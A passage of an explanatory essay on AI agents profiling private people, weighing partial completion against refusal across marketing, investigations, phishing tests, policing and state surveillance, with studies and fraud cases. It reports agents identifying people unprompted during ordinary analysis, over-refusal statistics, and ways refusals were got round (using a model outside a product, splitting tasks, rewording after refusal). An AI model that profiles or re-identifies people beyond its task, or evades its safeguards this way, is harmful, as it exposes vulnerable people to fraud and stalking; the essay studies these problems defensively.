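| OpenAI's usage policies | Unauthorised profiling, and exploiting vulnerabilities | In general terms |
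| OpenAI's *Model Spec* | Disclosing private information, and targeted political persuasion | In a political example |
| Google's policy | Tracking people, and using data without legally required consent | None |

### Dual-use requests and questions about purpose

A dual-use request is one whose answer could serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Developers allow much of this help. OpenAI wants its models to tell a shopkeeper about common shoplifting methods, but to refuse tips on getting away with shoplifting. It accepts that a thief could pose as a shopkeeper, and treats that as human misuse to handle under its usage policies. If a user reveals an illegal purpose, its models should withhold even information they would otherwise give. Anthropic supports searching for security flaws if the system's owner consents. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic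 work, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

The reasoning in the shoplifting example also applies to general knowledge about people's weaknesses. A bank can train its staff with an account of how fraudsters exploit bereavement, and that account tells an experienced fraudster little. Adding instructions for exploiting Denise Harrow's bereavement would not improve the training, but it would give the fraudster most of what he needs.

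OpenAI makes another exception for material that users supply. A model may extract names and phone numbers from an alumni directory the user uploaded, because the user already has them. It may not add private details or fill in missing ones. If the marketer pasted in the bookkeeper's posts, an agent could summarise them under this exception, but concluding that she is lonely would add a private detail.

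OpenAI tells its models never to ask requesters about their purpose in order to decide whether to refuse. When the intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the model should assume the best and help. A good argument for this is that dishonest requesters can lie, and honest ones would have to justify themselves for nothing.

Yet in the example of the mayor's mobile number, the recommended answer is for the model to ask the user why he wants to reach her, so that it can suggest an official channel. The model doesn't give out the number, whatever his reason.

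An agent can ask in the same way during research. If it asks the investigator what he needs to establish, his answer determines which facts about the bookkeeper are relevant. If he says he suspects her of taking the money, the agent can look for a court judgment about a debt. He gains little by lying, because the agent still doesn't tell him how to frighten her with that debt. A question is much less useful when the agent's decision depends entirely on whether it believes the answer, as when a stranger says he wants to know a widow's fears in order to protect her.

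### Partial completion

One of OpenAI's examples shows how to do the legitimate part of a task. A user who wants to propose a business partnership to the employees of a company called Acme asks for a list of everyone who works there, with their email and home addresses, telephone numbers, social security numbers and credit card details. The model should decline to share the private details and suggest another way to start the conversation. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model sets out to collect everything, or if it says only that it can't help. It is also a violation to refuse to list estate agents in a Texas town on the grounds that they are private individuals.

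The agent could tell the marketer where the bookkeeper works and recommend sending her a plain letter that sets out the firm's services and fees. It would leave out her remark about weekends, the inference that she is lonely, and any advice based on either.

An agent that leaves something out also has to say so. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be open about declining and should not hand over weaker work while pretending that it is complete. Otherwise, an investigator whose report omits debts, for example, could wrongly conclude that the agent had looked for them and found none.

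An agent that explains an omission too specifically reveals what it meant to withhold. A marketer who reads "I have left out signs that she is lonely" learns that she seems lonely. OpenAI has a useful rule for a related case, where local law requires a model to omit something. The model must state what type of information it removed and why, without revealing the content. An agent could adapt this rule by writing that it does not report on people's health, family life or state of mind when the aim is to sell them something.

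Even this wording can reveal who is vulnerable when the task covers a list of people. If the marketer supplies 500 names and the agent adds the notice only to the 60 entries where it withheld a finding, the marketer learns which 60 people probably have a weakness. The agent can avoid this by putting one notice at the top of the report, worded the same whether or not it found anything.

### When a profile emerges partway through a task

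An agent can prevent some profiling by setting limits before it starts. OpenAI requires the assistant and the user to share an understanding of which sub-goals it may pursue, what data it may use and when it must stop to ask. In OpenAI's example, an assistant states the dates, hotel area and budget before booking a business trip, and invites corrections. An agent given the marketer's list could say at the outset that it will research people's work and published business contacts, but not their health, families or grief. The marketer could then object before the agent has collected anything.

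Such an agreement would not have stopped the agent from reading the bookkeeper's death notice, because it came across the notice while checking that it had the right person. It needs the notice only for that check, so it can then record that it has confirmed her identity and delete the rest from its notes.

Deleting conclusions about a person's vulnerabilities early is safer than editing them out of the final report. The research agent that Chen and colleagues built draws conclusions across its sources after each round of searching, which help determine what it searches for next. If such an agent concluded in an early round that a woman was lonely, it might spend later rounds finding more evidence of her loneliness. Removing the conclusion from the final report would still leave the whole profile in the agent's files, where the requester or another agent could find it.

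Sometimes the agent will notice the profiling only when it reviews its draft. It should then remove the passage and the notes used to write it, finish the legitimate part of the task, and tell the requester what kind of material it withheld.

Whether a refusal comes too late depends on what the agent has already produced. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a safety report published in June 2026, describes a model that built a taxonomy for profiling people but declined to apply it. That was a sensible place to stop, since a general scheme, like a market segment, names nobody. But applying a finished scheme to a list of names is easy, and a requester could do it with a simpler tool. If the requester has already said he wants to use the scheme on particular people, the agent has reason to stop before writing it. This single case doesn't show how often the model would stop at that point.

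An agent that hands parts of a task to other agents (sub-agents) has to pass on its limits. OpenAI requires every sub-agent, and any sub-agent below it, to work within the same scope and to obey later changes, including an order to stop. The main agent also has to pass on the purpose of the task. A sub-agent told only to summarise a choir's page has no reason to leave out a remark about weekends, because nothing in its instructions connects the remark with a sales call. The main agent can also request only what it needs, such as a job title and a business address, so that the sub-agent doesn't have to return everything it has read.

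### Refusals with and without web search

OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models do not yet fully follow its written rules, the *Model Spec*. Researchers measure part of the difference between rules and behavior with the refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines.

Chen and colleagues asked for profiles of 30 first authors from a recent computer science conference, all of whom had consented. They gave each model or product only a person's name and main affiliation, then manually checked every fact it returned.

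| How the system worked | Refusal rate | Share of reported facts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, without web search | DeepSeek V3 0%, GPT-4o 10%, Doubao 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro 70%, Qwen3 Coder 97% | 0% to 7% |
| With web search | 0% for DeepSeek V3, Doubao 1.5 Pro, Qwen3 Coder, GPT-4o and Perplexity | 3% to 71% |
| With web search and extended reasoning | 0% for DeepSeek R1, Doubao 1.5 Pro, Qwen3 Coder, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o | 2% to 92% |
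| Deep research modes, which search at length and write a report | Gemini 2.5 Pro 100%, others 0% | 1% to 57% |
| The researchers' own agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 3%, Qwen3 Coder 17%, GPT-4o 30% | 78% to 93% |

Models often refused when they could not search, but almost never refused when they could. Chen and colleagues conclude that commercial models lack a safeguard against such requests, and that extended reasoning does not help the models recognise them.

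The refusals without search seem to come mostly from inability. The models that answered from memory got almost everything wrong, so a model that declined may have had nothing to report. Qwen3 Coder declined 29 of the 30 requests without search and none with it. If it had objected to profiling a stranger, access to the web should have made it more cautious, because it could then do real harm. The refusals could also fall between inability and objection, because developers train models not to invent facts about people. That training is a useful safeguard against false claims, but it doesn't prevent profiling once a model can look up true ones.

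Gemini's deep research mode is the clearest exception. It declined all 30 requests, while the same model declined none with ordinary search and reasoning and one inside the researchers' own agent. The refusals weren't due to inability, so Google had probably added an instruction or a filter to that mode. A developer can therefore make a research product refuse, but the refusals may disappear when someone uses the same model outside that product. Dividing a task into small steps can also reduce refusals, since no single step looks like a profile.

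A refusal rate of zero is not necessarily a failure here. Someone introducing a speaker at a conference might ask about a researcher by name and university, and most of the answer would be on her professional page. By that standard, the product with the 100% refusal rate declined some legitimate requests. Chen and colleagues chose academics because so much about them is public and easy to verify, so the results may not hold for a small-town bookkeeper with little public information. They also tested requests for a dossier, and a model that readily lists a professor's papers might still refuse to describe her fears.

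A more willing agent isn't necessarily more dangerous, either. With search, DeepSeek V3 declined no requests, but only 3% of the facts it reported were correct. A requester who relied on it would have learned little about the intended person and might have acted on false claims. The researchers' own agent declined some requests, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro it found about 96 facts per person, 93% of them correct. Human experts found about 15, all correct, in 18 minutes.

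Chen and colleagues also examined ten large social media platforms and apps with built-in AI features. Half explicitly let those features draw on what users publish. In some cases, AI tools still produced profiles containing details such as telephone numbers after the original posts were gone. The researchers reported these problems to the affected platforms. Some never replied, others only confirmed receipt, two asked for details, and one indicated it would act.

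### Identification that nobody requested

Chen's test doesn't distinguish inability from restraint, because the models had to find the information first. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, avoided this problem by giving models all the data they needed. Their benchmark, InferLink, consists of pairs of invented tables, one with identified people and one anonymous. Each table has ten records, and exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five attributes, two of them rare enough to identify that person.

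The researchers wrote three requests for each of 60 pairs. The first asked for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write product reviews also spend more. The second asked the agent to find anyone who appeared in both tables. The third gave a particular customer's number and asked for that customer's anonymous record. The researchers ran o4-mini, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 on all 180 requests, then repeated the runs with an added instruction not to match records across the tables, to refuse requests to find a specific person and to offer statistics about the group instead.

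The figures below show results first without the instruction, then with it. The task score measures how well the agent did what the user asked.

| Request | Measure | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | Identified the person | 40%, then 5% | 13%, then 0% | 77%, then 7% |
| | Task score out of 100 | 82, then 75 | 87, then 77 | 97, then 92 |
| Find anyone in both tables | Identified the person | 48%, then 7% | 85%, then 0% | 92%, then 7% |
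| | Task score out of 100 | 73, then 63 | 85, then 79 | 98, then 82 |
| Find a particular customer | Identified the person | 72%, then 20% | 85%, then 2% | 98%, then 3% |
| | Task score out of 100 | 77, then 60 | 87, then 82 | 99, then 45 |

The ordinary analysis matters most for agents like the marketer's, because nobody had asked for anyone to be identified. Claude 4.5 still identified the person in 46 of 60 cases. It rarely needed to, since it still scored 92 after the instruction had almost stopped it from identifying people. In the bookkeeper's case, the agent similarly reached a sensitive conclusion as a by-product of an innocent goal.

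Without the privacy instruction, the models refused none of the ordinary analyses and few of the other requests. Among those other requests, Claude 4.5 declined at most 10% of any group of 20 cases, o4-mini at most 20% and GPT-5 at most 25%. GPT-5's highest rate came when a request combined a particular customer with places and times. Ko and colleagues suspect that this combination looks like tracking someone, whereas habits and preferences look like routine analysis even with a customer's number attached. If that is right, a model could detect stalking and still miss a susceptibility profile, which consists mostly of traits and circumstances.

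The tables are tiny and artificial, and identifying someone is different from describing a weakness, though it often comes just before it. The researchers also gave a Gemini agent with web access 40 real search histories from a set that AOL released in 2006 without users' names. The agent identified ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Once a search history has a name, every query in it about illness, debt or a family crisis can be linked to that person.

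All the models in both studies now have successors, so the exact rates describe older systems. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and GPT-5 were removed from ChatGPT in February 2026, though they were still available to developers at the time. The effect of a single instruction is more likely to hold for newer models, because it shows how much a model's behavior depends on what a developer or business tells it to do.

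### The cost of refusing too much

In the ordinary analyses, the privacy instruction lowered task scores by five to ten points, and its benefit varied greatly between models. Over 100 such tasks, it would prevent about 70 identifications by Claude 4.5 and lower the average score by five points. It would prevent 13 identifications by GPT-5, which seldom identified anyone even without the instruction, and lower the average score by ten points. A business that used GPT-5 for routine statistics could reasonably decide that the instruction wasn't worth the lower scores, unless a single identification would do serious damage.

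The largest loss came when users asked the agent to identify a particular customer. Claude 4.5's score fell from 99 to 45, which Ko and colleagues call substantial over-refusal. That label is partly unfair, because the agent had instructions to refuse exactly this kind of request, so obeying them lowered its score. But some of the requests were reasonable. In one, a shop suspected a customer of boosting its product ratings with anonymous reviews, which a fraud team may need to investigate. GPT-5's score, by contrast, fell by only five points although it identified almost nobody, which suggests that it found more useful work to do within the same limit.

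This difference favours partial completion over outright refusal. In the invented example used earlier, 20 of 1,000 requesters are fraudsters, and susceptibility profiles would cause an expected loss of $50,000. If an honest requester loses $100 worth of work when the agent refuses the whole task, refusing everyone would cost the 980 honest requesters $98,000, nearly twice the loss it prevents. If each loses only $5 when the agent leaves out the subject's weaknesses, the total cost would be $4,900. This would prevent the same loss as long as the rest of the report doesn't help the fraudsters. A business address might help them a little, but they could get that from a staff page.

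The volunteers who had read dossiers about themselves were more willing to see assistants refuse, but their questionnaire did not include the option of leaving out only the harmful part. For most requests about a private individual, that option protects the subject and burdens everyone else much less than refusal does. Outright refusal is still right when no part of the request is legitimate, as when someone asks only what would make a particular widow hand over her savings.

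## Where to stop in investigations and security testing

Investigators and security testers have a better reason than marketers to know about people's weaknesses, because finding weaknesses is often their job. The four questions for deciding what to leave out of a report still apply, and they are enough to decide most requests in this field. They don't cover requests for someone's address, which are among the most dangerous.

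### Phishing tests at work

Suppose the wholesaler hires a security firm to test whether a fraudster could trick its staff into paying him. The tester gives an agent the staff page and asks for the email each employee is most likely to fall for. The agent could write to Denise Harrow about her late husband's pension. It could also pose as a supplier that has changed its bank account, since she pays the invoices. Both messages are realistic, but the agent should write only the one from the supplier.

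The wholesaler's permission covers its own email system, payment procedures and employees' working time. The wholesaler can't agree on a bookkeeper's behalf to a search of her choir's page. Even if she agreed herself, she might do so only because she feared for her job, which is why European data protection regulators are wary of consent that employers obtain from staff.

Professional codes protect employees less than one might expect. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard, a guide written by security professionals, warns that some pretexts that work for real attackers may be unacceptable in a company, and it tells testers to have the client approve every pretext in writing. This protects the tester if the client later complains, but the employees have no say, and clients sometimes approve cruel messages. In December 2020, the web company GoDaddy sent its staff a test email promising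 a $650 holiday bonus. About 500 people fell for it, and the company apologised. In 2024, the University of California, Santa Cruz apologised for a test that announced a case of Ebola on campus. Neither message required research on individuals, but a tester with an AI agent could send each employee the message that would hurt that person most.

Ordinary work messages catch plenty of people, so a test can expose a firm's weaknesses without exploiting bereavement. In a large trial at UC San Diego Health, published in 2025, 31% of recipients clicked on a false notice about holiday policy. A tester could object that criminals do exploit bereavement, so a test that avoids it makes the firm look safer than it is. But if the bookkeeper clicks on a message about her husband, the firm learns mainly that she is grieving, which it already knew. It would learn more from checking whether anyone phones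 a supplier before changing its bank details, because that safeguard works whatever the fraudster writes.

The objection is more convincing when foreign spies do study a defence company's engineers. Such a company can ask for volunteers, tell them that testers may use details of their private lives, and let them set limits or withdraw without their managers knowing. Because the volunteers have agreed, the four questions no longer rule out the findings.

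### Profiles written for the person they describe

The system Miyamoto and colleagues designed to protect Japanese academics from whaling shows how much a defender can do with work roles alone. The researchers instructed the profiling agent not to infer or expose sensitive attributes, such as health or political views, that aren't directly relevant to a professor's work. The agent that generates possible attacks describes them only in general terms and may not write a ready-to-send email. A typical scenario is a false request from the research office at the end of the financial year, when professors are busy with grant reports.

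The agent that checks the professor's incoming mail labels each message as safe, suspicious or dangerous, explains why and recommends a response, but leaves the decision to her. Miyamoto and colleagues tried this on two consenting members of their own research group. The agent flagged invented emails from grant administrators and gave a low to moderate risk rating to a message with a newspaper article attached. The trial used only two participants and a few sample emails, so it shows that the parts work together but not that they catch more fraud than an ordinary filter.

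In *Social-HUMINT*, Casoria and Romano (2026) tried to measure how far people's public online information exposes them to such attacks. Fourteen cybersecurity professionals gave written consent. Language models read their LinkedIn and Facebook pages, listed facts about them and inferred further attributes, such as their tone of communication, their caution about security and their access within their organisation. Each profile took about eight and a half minutes and cost about $0.16. The participants confirmed 98% of the listed facts and rated the inferences 4.73 out of 5 on average.

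The researchers then asked each participant 12 questions about how they would prefer someone to approach them, each with four answers drawn from the profile. The system predicted the participant's first choice about 52% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was best at predicting preferences about communication, such as tone and language, and worst at predicting which personal interests would appeal.

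Nobody in the study received a deceptive message, and ranking four options on a form is very different from falling for a fraud. People also tend to accept flattering or vague descriptions of themselves, which may have raised the ratings. The result is still worrying because the system did better than chance for all 14 participants, including those who posted little.

When such a report goes to its subject, she has agreed to it and can correct it, and a description of how to influence her serves as a warning. For example, an agent working for Denise Harrow could tell her that strangers can see she is recently widowed and about to sell a house. It could warn her that some may pose as pension administrators and suggest that she call back on a number she already has. A fraudster would want the same information, and anyone can claim to be Denise Harrow, so the agent needs to be sure who is asking.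 If it can't confirm her identity, it can explain how people can look themselves up online and which posts to remove.

Her report should also say as little as possible about other people. Miyamoto and colleagues' format identifies secretaries by role but co-authors by name. A warning about false messages from "a co-author on a current grant" would often be enough.

Casoria and Romano want organisations to use such tools to measure their users' exposure. An employer that received the full results would have a guide to approaching each employee. Instead, each employee can receive her own report while the employer receives only totals, such as how many staff have published details of who approves payments. In a firm with one bookkeeper, even a total can identify her. The employer has a fair reason to want to know where the gaps are, since it bears the loss if she pays a fraudster. For that,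 it needs to know what its own staff page reveals about payments, and it can change that page without knowing anything about her life outside work.

### Relevance to the inquiry

The Berkeley Protocol is a guide to online investigations of human rights abuses, first published in 2020 by the UN's human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley. Under its principle of data minimisation, investigators should collect information only if they can state a purpose for it, need it for that purpose, and keep the collection proportionate. The Protocol was written for war crimes and similar cases, but an agent can apply the same test when investigating a bookkeeper or a debtor.

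| Request | What belongs in the report | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| An investigator asks why the wholesaler paid invoices twice | Who approved each payment, any links between staff and the supplier, a court judgment for debt if other evidence points to that person | Bereavement, loneliness, how to use a debt in an interview |
| A company checks the wholesaler's owner before buying the firm | Lawsuits, insolvencies, undisclosed business interests | The state of his marriage, how low a price he would accept under strain |
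| A reporter asks whether gambling debts explain a councillor's vote for a casino | The debts, who holds them, what he declared | His daughter's illness, which relative would talk under pressure |
| A collection agency looks for a debtor who has moved | Her current address, and evidence that she is the right person | Whom she would least like to know about the debt |

American law sets a similar limit for debt collectors. A collector who asks other people how to find a debtor may ask only for her home address, home telephone number and workplace, and may not tell them that she owes anything.

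The company buying the wholesaler has a good argument for knowing about the owner's health, because if he is seriously ill, the firm may soon lose the person its customers trust, and that affects what it is worth. But the buyer would also learn that the owner may have to sell quickly. The agent can report how far the business depends on him and suggest that the buyer ask about his plans, as buyers normally do. The owner can then get advice and decide what to disclose.

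Sometimes a fact that answers the inquiry also gives the requester leverage over someone. If the manager who approved the double payments is having an affair with the supplier's owner, the investigator needs to know, because it may explain the payments. The agent can report that the two have a personal relationship that neither declared, and give the evidence for it without intimate details. However the report is worded, the investigator could still threaten to tell the manager's wife, so the agent should also recommend that as few people as possible read it.

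The investigator also asked how to get the bookkeeper to talk openly. The Méndez Principles, interviewing standards that a group of international experts published in 2021, treat vulnerability as something an interviewer has to accommodate. Accommodating it also helps the inquiry, since people under pressure may say things that aren't true. An agent can advise the investigator to ask open questions, offer breaks and let the bookkeeper bring someone with her. These are good practice with any witness, so the advice doesn't have to mention her grief.

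Tracing a missing relative is harder, because the relative may have chosen to disappear. Suppose a man asks an agent to find his sister, who stopped answering him two years ago. He may be worried about her, or she may have left to get away from him. The Salvation Army's family tracing service in Britain looks for missing relatives but doesn't pass on their addresses without their permission. An agent can follow the same rule by helping the man write a letter for such a service to forward. If he has reason to think she is ill or in danger, the police can visit her and tell him she is safe without saying where she is.

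### A requester who may be a stalker

In 1999, Liam Youens paid Docusearch, an online investigation firm, to find out where Amy Boyer worked. He had been obsessed with her for years. A contractor for the firm got the answer by calling her under a pretext. Youens drove to her workplace and shot her dead as she left. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), the New Hampshire Supreme Court held that investigators must take reasonable care before giving someone's personal information to a client, because stalking is a foreseeable risk.

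The four questions would not have stopped Docusearch, because a person's workplace is not a psychological weakness. An agent therefore needs a separate rule for information that lets someone reach a private individual. It can usually pass on a business address that an employer publishes so that people can get in touch, such as the one on the wholesaler's staff page. If a requester has a personal interest in someone, the agent should not work out where she lives or spends her time, and it should withhold even a published address if the conversation suggests that he is pursuing her. If the agent learns that she has changed her name, closed her accounts or moved without telling him, it should treat this as evidence that she does not want him to find her.

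A victim may make the same request. A woman might say that her former husband has threatened her and ask where he lives now so that she knows which streets to avoid, but an abuser could tell the same story.

The cost comparison used for fraud shows that even a small share of dangerous requesters can justify withholding an address. Suppose that having the address makes a dangerous requester one percentage point more likely to kill someone, and that a life is worth $10 million. Giving a dangerous requester the address then causes an expected loss of $100,000. If an honest requester loses $500 worth of help when the agent withholds it, withholding does less harm overall once about one requester in 200 is dangerous. These figures are invented, and the $500 could be far too low, because the woman's life may also be at stake if she has no other way to learn that he has moved into her street.

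The answer therefore depends on whether she can get the information another way. In England and Wales, she can ask the police under Clare's Law whether a current or former partner has a history of abuse. In much of the United States, she can register with VINE, which notifies people when an offender leaves custody. A domestic abuse adviser or a lawyer can help her apply for a protective order. The agent can help her prepare for any of these, for example by putting his threats in order by date. It should not offer a rough location as a compromise, because learning that someone is still in the same town would also help a stalker.

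A cautious agent will fail some victims when the police are slow and nobody answers the adviser's phone. A specialist service that has interviewed the woman could reasonably allow its own agent to do more.

### People who make threats and people who protest

Protective intelligence, the work of finding and assessing people who may attack someone, is one of the few fields in which an investigator has to study a stranger's state of mind. In a 1999 study for the United States Secret Service, Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil examined 83 people who had attacked prominent figures in the country, or approached them to do so, since 1949. Fewer than a tenth had sent a direct threat to the target or the police. Investigators who look only for threats will miss most attackers, so Fein and Vossekuil recommend examining behaviour, such as getting a weapon or learning a target's movements. Their guide for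 investigators also asks about despair and recent losses.

When a man has threatened someone and bought a rifle, the four questions allow an agent to help a security team assess how dangerous he is and whether a relative or a doctor might calm him. His despair is part of what the team is investigating, and he could accept a duty not to threaten people. The agent should not advise the team on how to provoke him into a crime that would get him arrested.

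Such work becomes hard to justify when it starts from people's opinions. In September 2026, the reporter Daniel Boguslaw described in *The American Prospect* how Anthropic watches for threats to its staff. The company tracks concerning behaviour through what it calls a "person-of-interest process" and reports some people to the police. A job advertisement for an intelligence specialist listed activism among the threats to investigate, alongside terrorism and crime. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

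The cases in Boguslaw's article differ in how well they justify collecting information about people. In one, an outside monitoring firm warned Anthropic about an hour ahead that protesters had moved their start time forward, and the security team took an executive to his hotel by another route, which required knowing only the time and place of the protest. In another, Anthropic told San Francisco police that a man had written to Claude saying he had bought a semi-automatic rifle and had the company's chief executive "in his sights". He later told a newspaper that he was joking. Naming a weapon and a target is good reason to assess someone, but Anthropic made it harder for the police to judge whether he meant it by declining, under its own policy, to show them his messages.

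Anthropic told *The Wall Street Journal* that it was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents it reported. This suggests its process finds some of the right people. It may also find the wrong ones, but Boguslaw doesn't say how many of the people Anthropic tracked never did anything.

Suppose a security manager asks an agent to research the organisers of a protest outside his office and say what would make them call it off. The agent can report the time, the route, the likely size and whether the group's earlier protests turned violent. It should leave out the organisers' debts, families and fears, and any advice on which of them would give in. The manager may answer that violence sometimes comes from within a peaceful group. If one organiser posts a threat, that is a reason for the agent to help assess that person.

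### Police and state profiling

A police force's good name does not guarantee the motives of each officer, even if an agent might trust police more than other requesters because courts and supervisors are supposed to check how they use legal powers that private investigators lack. IAPP's *BuzzFeed News investigation reveals law enforcement use of Clearview AI* (2021) relays the finding that more than 7,000 people at 1,803 American agencies had run searches with Clearview's face-recognition software. Some had searched for protesters, or for their own friends and relatives, and their superiors often didn't know that staff were using the tool. In Kansas, a police chief used number-plate cameras to track his former girlfriend's car more than 100 times.

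A record of every search could expose an officer who looks up a former girlfriend. Thomson Reuters' *AI investigation tool* advertises a product that keeps such a record, listing each search, the sources consulted and the order of the steps. The record protects her only if someone other than the officer reads it.

Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* relays a September 2026 *WIRED* report that Clearview is testing its own agent, InquiryIQ. The prototype starts from a face-recognition match and searches the web for the person's aliases, employers, addresses, social media accounts and associates. Clearview says it has not released the tool to police, that humans would have to verify the results, and that automating the work could produce clearer records of how investigators found information.

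Verification may be difficult when the match itself is wrong. In 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid for thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited, after investigators there relied on a Clearview match. He spent nearly a week in jail. A dossier that accurately described his employer and friends would have made the wrong match look more convincing. An agent asked to research a suspect identified this way should begin with evidence that could rule him out, such as where he was on the day. It can wait to research his associates until the police have confirmed who he is, unless someone is in immediate danger.

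Other police tools start without a suspect. The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* describes a system from Flock, a company that sells number-plate cameras. In 14 of the prompts that *WIRED* examined, an officer needs only a place, a period and a kind of behaviour, without a name, plate or description. One prompt flags vehicles that visited at least three shops in three days. The results may include a gang of shoplifters along with a great many ordinary shoppers, and the tool can then attach names and addresses to them. Detectives do need ways to find unknown offenders, and an agent can help by reporting how many vehicles fit the pattern without identifying any until an officer has other evidence to narrow the list.

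Some governments use AI to find their critics. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes accounts that the company banned because they appeared to be linked to Chinese government bodies. One user asked ChatGPT who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. According to OpenAI, the models returned only public information, and the answers weren't in it. The critics were safe because the information wasn't public, but an agent that could deduce it from scattered traces might have exposed them. Another user wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of trips by Uyghurs classed as high-risk. OpenAI could not confirm whether anyone built it.

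A year later, the use of AI for state surveillance looked more routine. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) summarises cases that Anthropic uncovered. In Mali, one consultant to the security authorities used Claude to build a system that draws on mobile phone operators' data and compiles dossiers. In China, a religious affairs intelligence office that produces thousands of investigations a month replaced many teams of analysts. Chinese officials also used Claude to judge how politically sensitive people's posts were and to choose targets for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or closer monitoring.

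The four questions don't cover addresses, and they can also fail to cover a dossier on a dissident, because a political opinion isn't a weakness. The agent should refuse the whole task if its purpose is to punish or silence people for their views, since that makes every part of it illegitimate. A government may say, sometimes truthfully, that it is looking for terrorists. The agent can still help it investigate a named act of violence, which doesn't require ranking citizens by opinion.

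Refusal will not stop a determined state. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but Axios reports that Mali's government then ran its system locally with other models. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says that AI has mostly made state surveillance cheaper rather than changed whom governments target. If he is right, refusal can at least keep surveillance somewhat more expensive, especially for a lone contractor who depends on a commercial model.

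Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows why an agent should stop early in such a task. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic kept updating information on opposition politicians and used Claude to produce propaganda. When he asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, Claude refused, and he switched to anonymous sources. In Malaysia, when Claude refused requests from people running an election-manipulation platform, they proposed milder wording and kept building the same system. Once a requester has revealed a harmful purpose, the agent should judge later requests by that purpose, even if each one sounds harmless.

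## Where to stop in marketing, fundraising and recruitment

An investigator may finish a report without contacting its subject, but marketers, fundraisers and recruiters research people to get them to buy, give or change jobs. Two of the four questions are therefore usually easy to answer in their work. The subject has seldom agreed to the research, and nearly every finding is meant to help get her to act. It is harder to decide whether a finding concerns a weakness and whether using it serves her.

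| Request | What belongs in the report | What to leave out | Best argument for including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marketer asks who on a list is likeliest to buy | Who has a use for the product | Who finds it hard to say no | Firms have to recognise vulnerable people to treat them fairly |
| A salesperson wants a briefing before meeting a purchasing manager | Her role, what her company buys, what she has said in public about its needs | Her divorce, her fear of redundancy | Knowing about a recent death could prevent a hurtful blunder |
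| A charity asks which supporters might make a large gift | Past gifts, interest in the cause, wealth if supporters know that the charity checks it | Illness, loneliness, guilt | The money does good, and poorer supporters get fewer requests |
| A recruiter asks who could fill a post and what would attract them | Skills, experience, published work, what they have said they want from a job | Personality, health, family plans, money troubles | Someone in debt may be a risk in a job that involves handling money |

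### From an interest to a weakness

A seed company that writes to people who bought seeds last year is appealing to an interest. If it wrote to people because they find it hard to turn down a request, it would be targeting a weakness. An agent that has only a customer's record often cannot tell an interest from a weakness. Someone who bets every day may enjoy it or be unable to stop, and the list of bets looks much the same either way.

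It helps to look at what the requester is selling. Software that predicts who will answer a seed catalogue finds gardeners. If a fraudster uses the same software to predict who will respond to a letter asking for a fee to collect a non-existent prize, it finds people who are easy to deceive, because nobody who understood the letter would pay.

Epsilon, a Texas company and one of the largest marketing firms in the world, sold predictions of both kinds. It collected purchase records from its clients and, drawing on a database of 100 million American households, predicted who would respond to other clients' letters. Most of its clients could have been ordinary businesses such as seed companies. But Epsilon admitted in a settlement that employees in one unit knowingly sold lists to fraudsters from July 2008 to July 2017, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Marketing Company Agrees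 to Pay $150 Million for Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes*.

The fraudsters mainly sent two kinds of letter. One looked like an official notice that the reader had won a large sum and had to pay a fee or tax to claim it. In the other, an astrologer claimed to have had a vision about the reader and offered personal guidance for a fee. The letters were mass-produced, and people who paid received nothing of value.

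The unit sold these schemes data on more than 30 million people. Some of it came from other fraudsters and some from honest clients, including charities, so someone who had once given to a charity could end up on a fraudster's list.

In January 2021, Epsilon agreed to pay $150 million, including $127.5 million for victims, in a deal that deferred the criminal charge against the company. Two of its employees, however, went to prison. In September 2024, Robert Reger, a senior executive, was sentenced to ten years and David Lytle, a sales manager, to four, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Epsilon Senior Executive and Sales Manager Both Sentenced for Selling Data*. By then, the compensation scheme had returned $122 million to more than 200,000 people. Both men have appealed, and at a hearing in January 2026 the judges questioned the conspiracy case against the former business manager,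 as Konieczny (2026) reported in *10th Circ. Asked To Overturn Mail Scam Fraud Convictions*.

Two other firms had similar clients. KBM Group reached a settlement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Recognizes World Elder Abuse Awareness Day*. Macromark, a Connecticut mailing-list broker, pleaded guilty, according to the department's *List Brokerage Firm Pleads Guilty To Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes*.

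| Company | What it admitted | What it agreed to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon (2021) | Knowingly selling fraudsters data on more than 30 million people | $150 million, including $127.5 million for victims |
| KBM Group (2021) | Selling lists to the same kinds of scheme | $42 million, including $33.5 million for victims |
| Macromark (2020) | Supplying lists that led to losses of at least $9.5 million | $1 million in fines and forfeiture |

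One of Epsilon's clients bought nearly 100 lists and took more than $23.7 million from over 218,000 people, an average of about $109 each. The harm fell unevenly, as the client defrauded more than 12,000 of these people, about one in eighteen, over 20 times each.

The cases don't show how much the lists helped, because nobody compared them with names picked at random. Prosecutors called Macromark's lists essential to its fraudulent clients, though they had a reason to say so. But fraudsters kept paying for such lists for about a decade, so the lists probably worked better than random names.

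The buyers needed only names and addresses, with no mention of grief, debt or loneliness. An agent that checked its own report for psychological language would approve such a list. The company singled out vulnerable people by how it chose the names, so an agent asked to rank people has to examine the basis of the ranking as well as the text it produces. It should decline to rank people by how often they have paid for prize draws or psychic readings, even without proof that the requester is dishonest.

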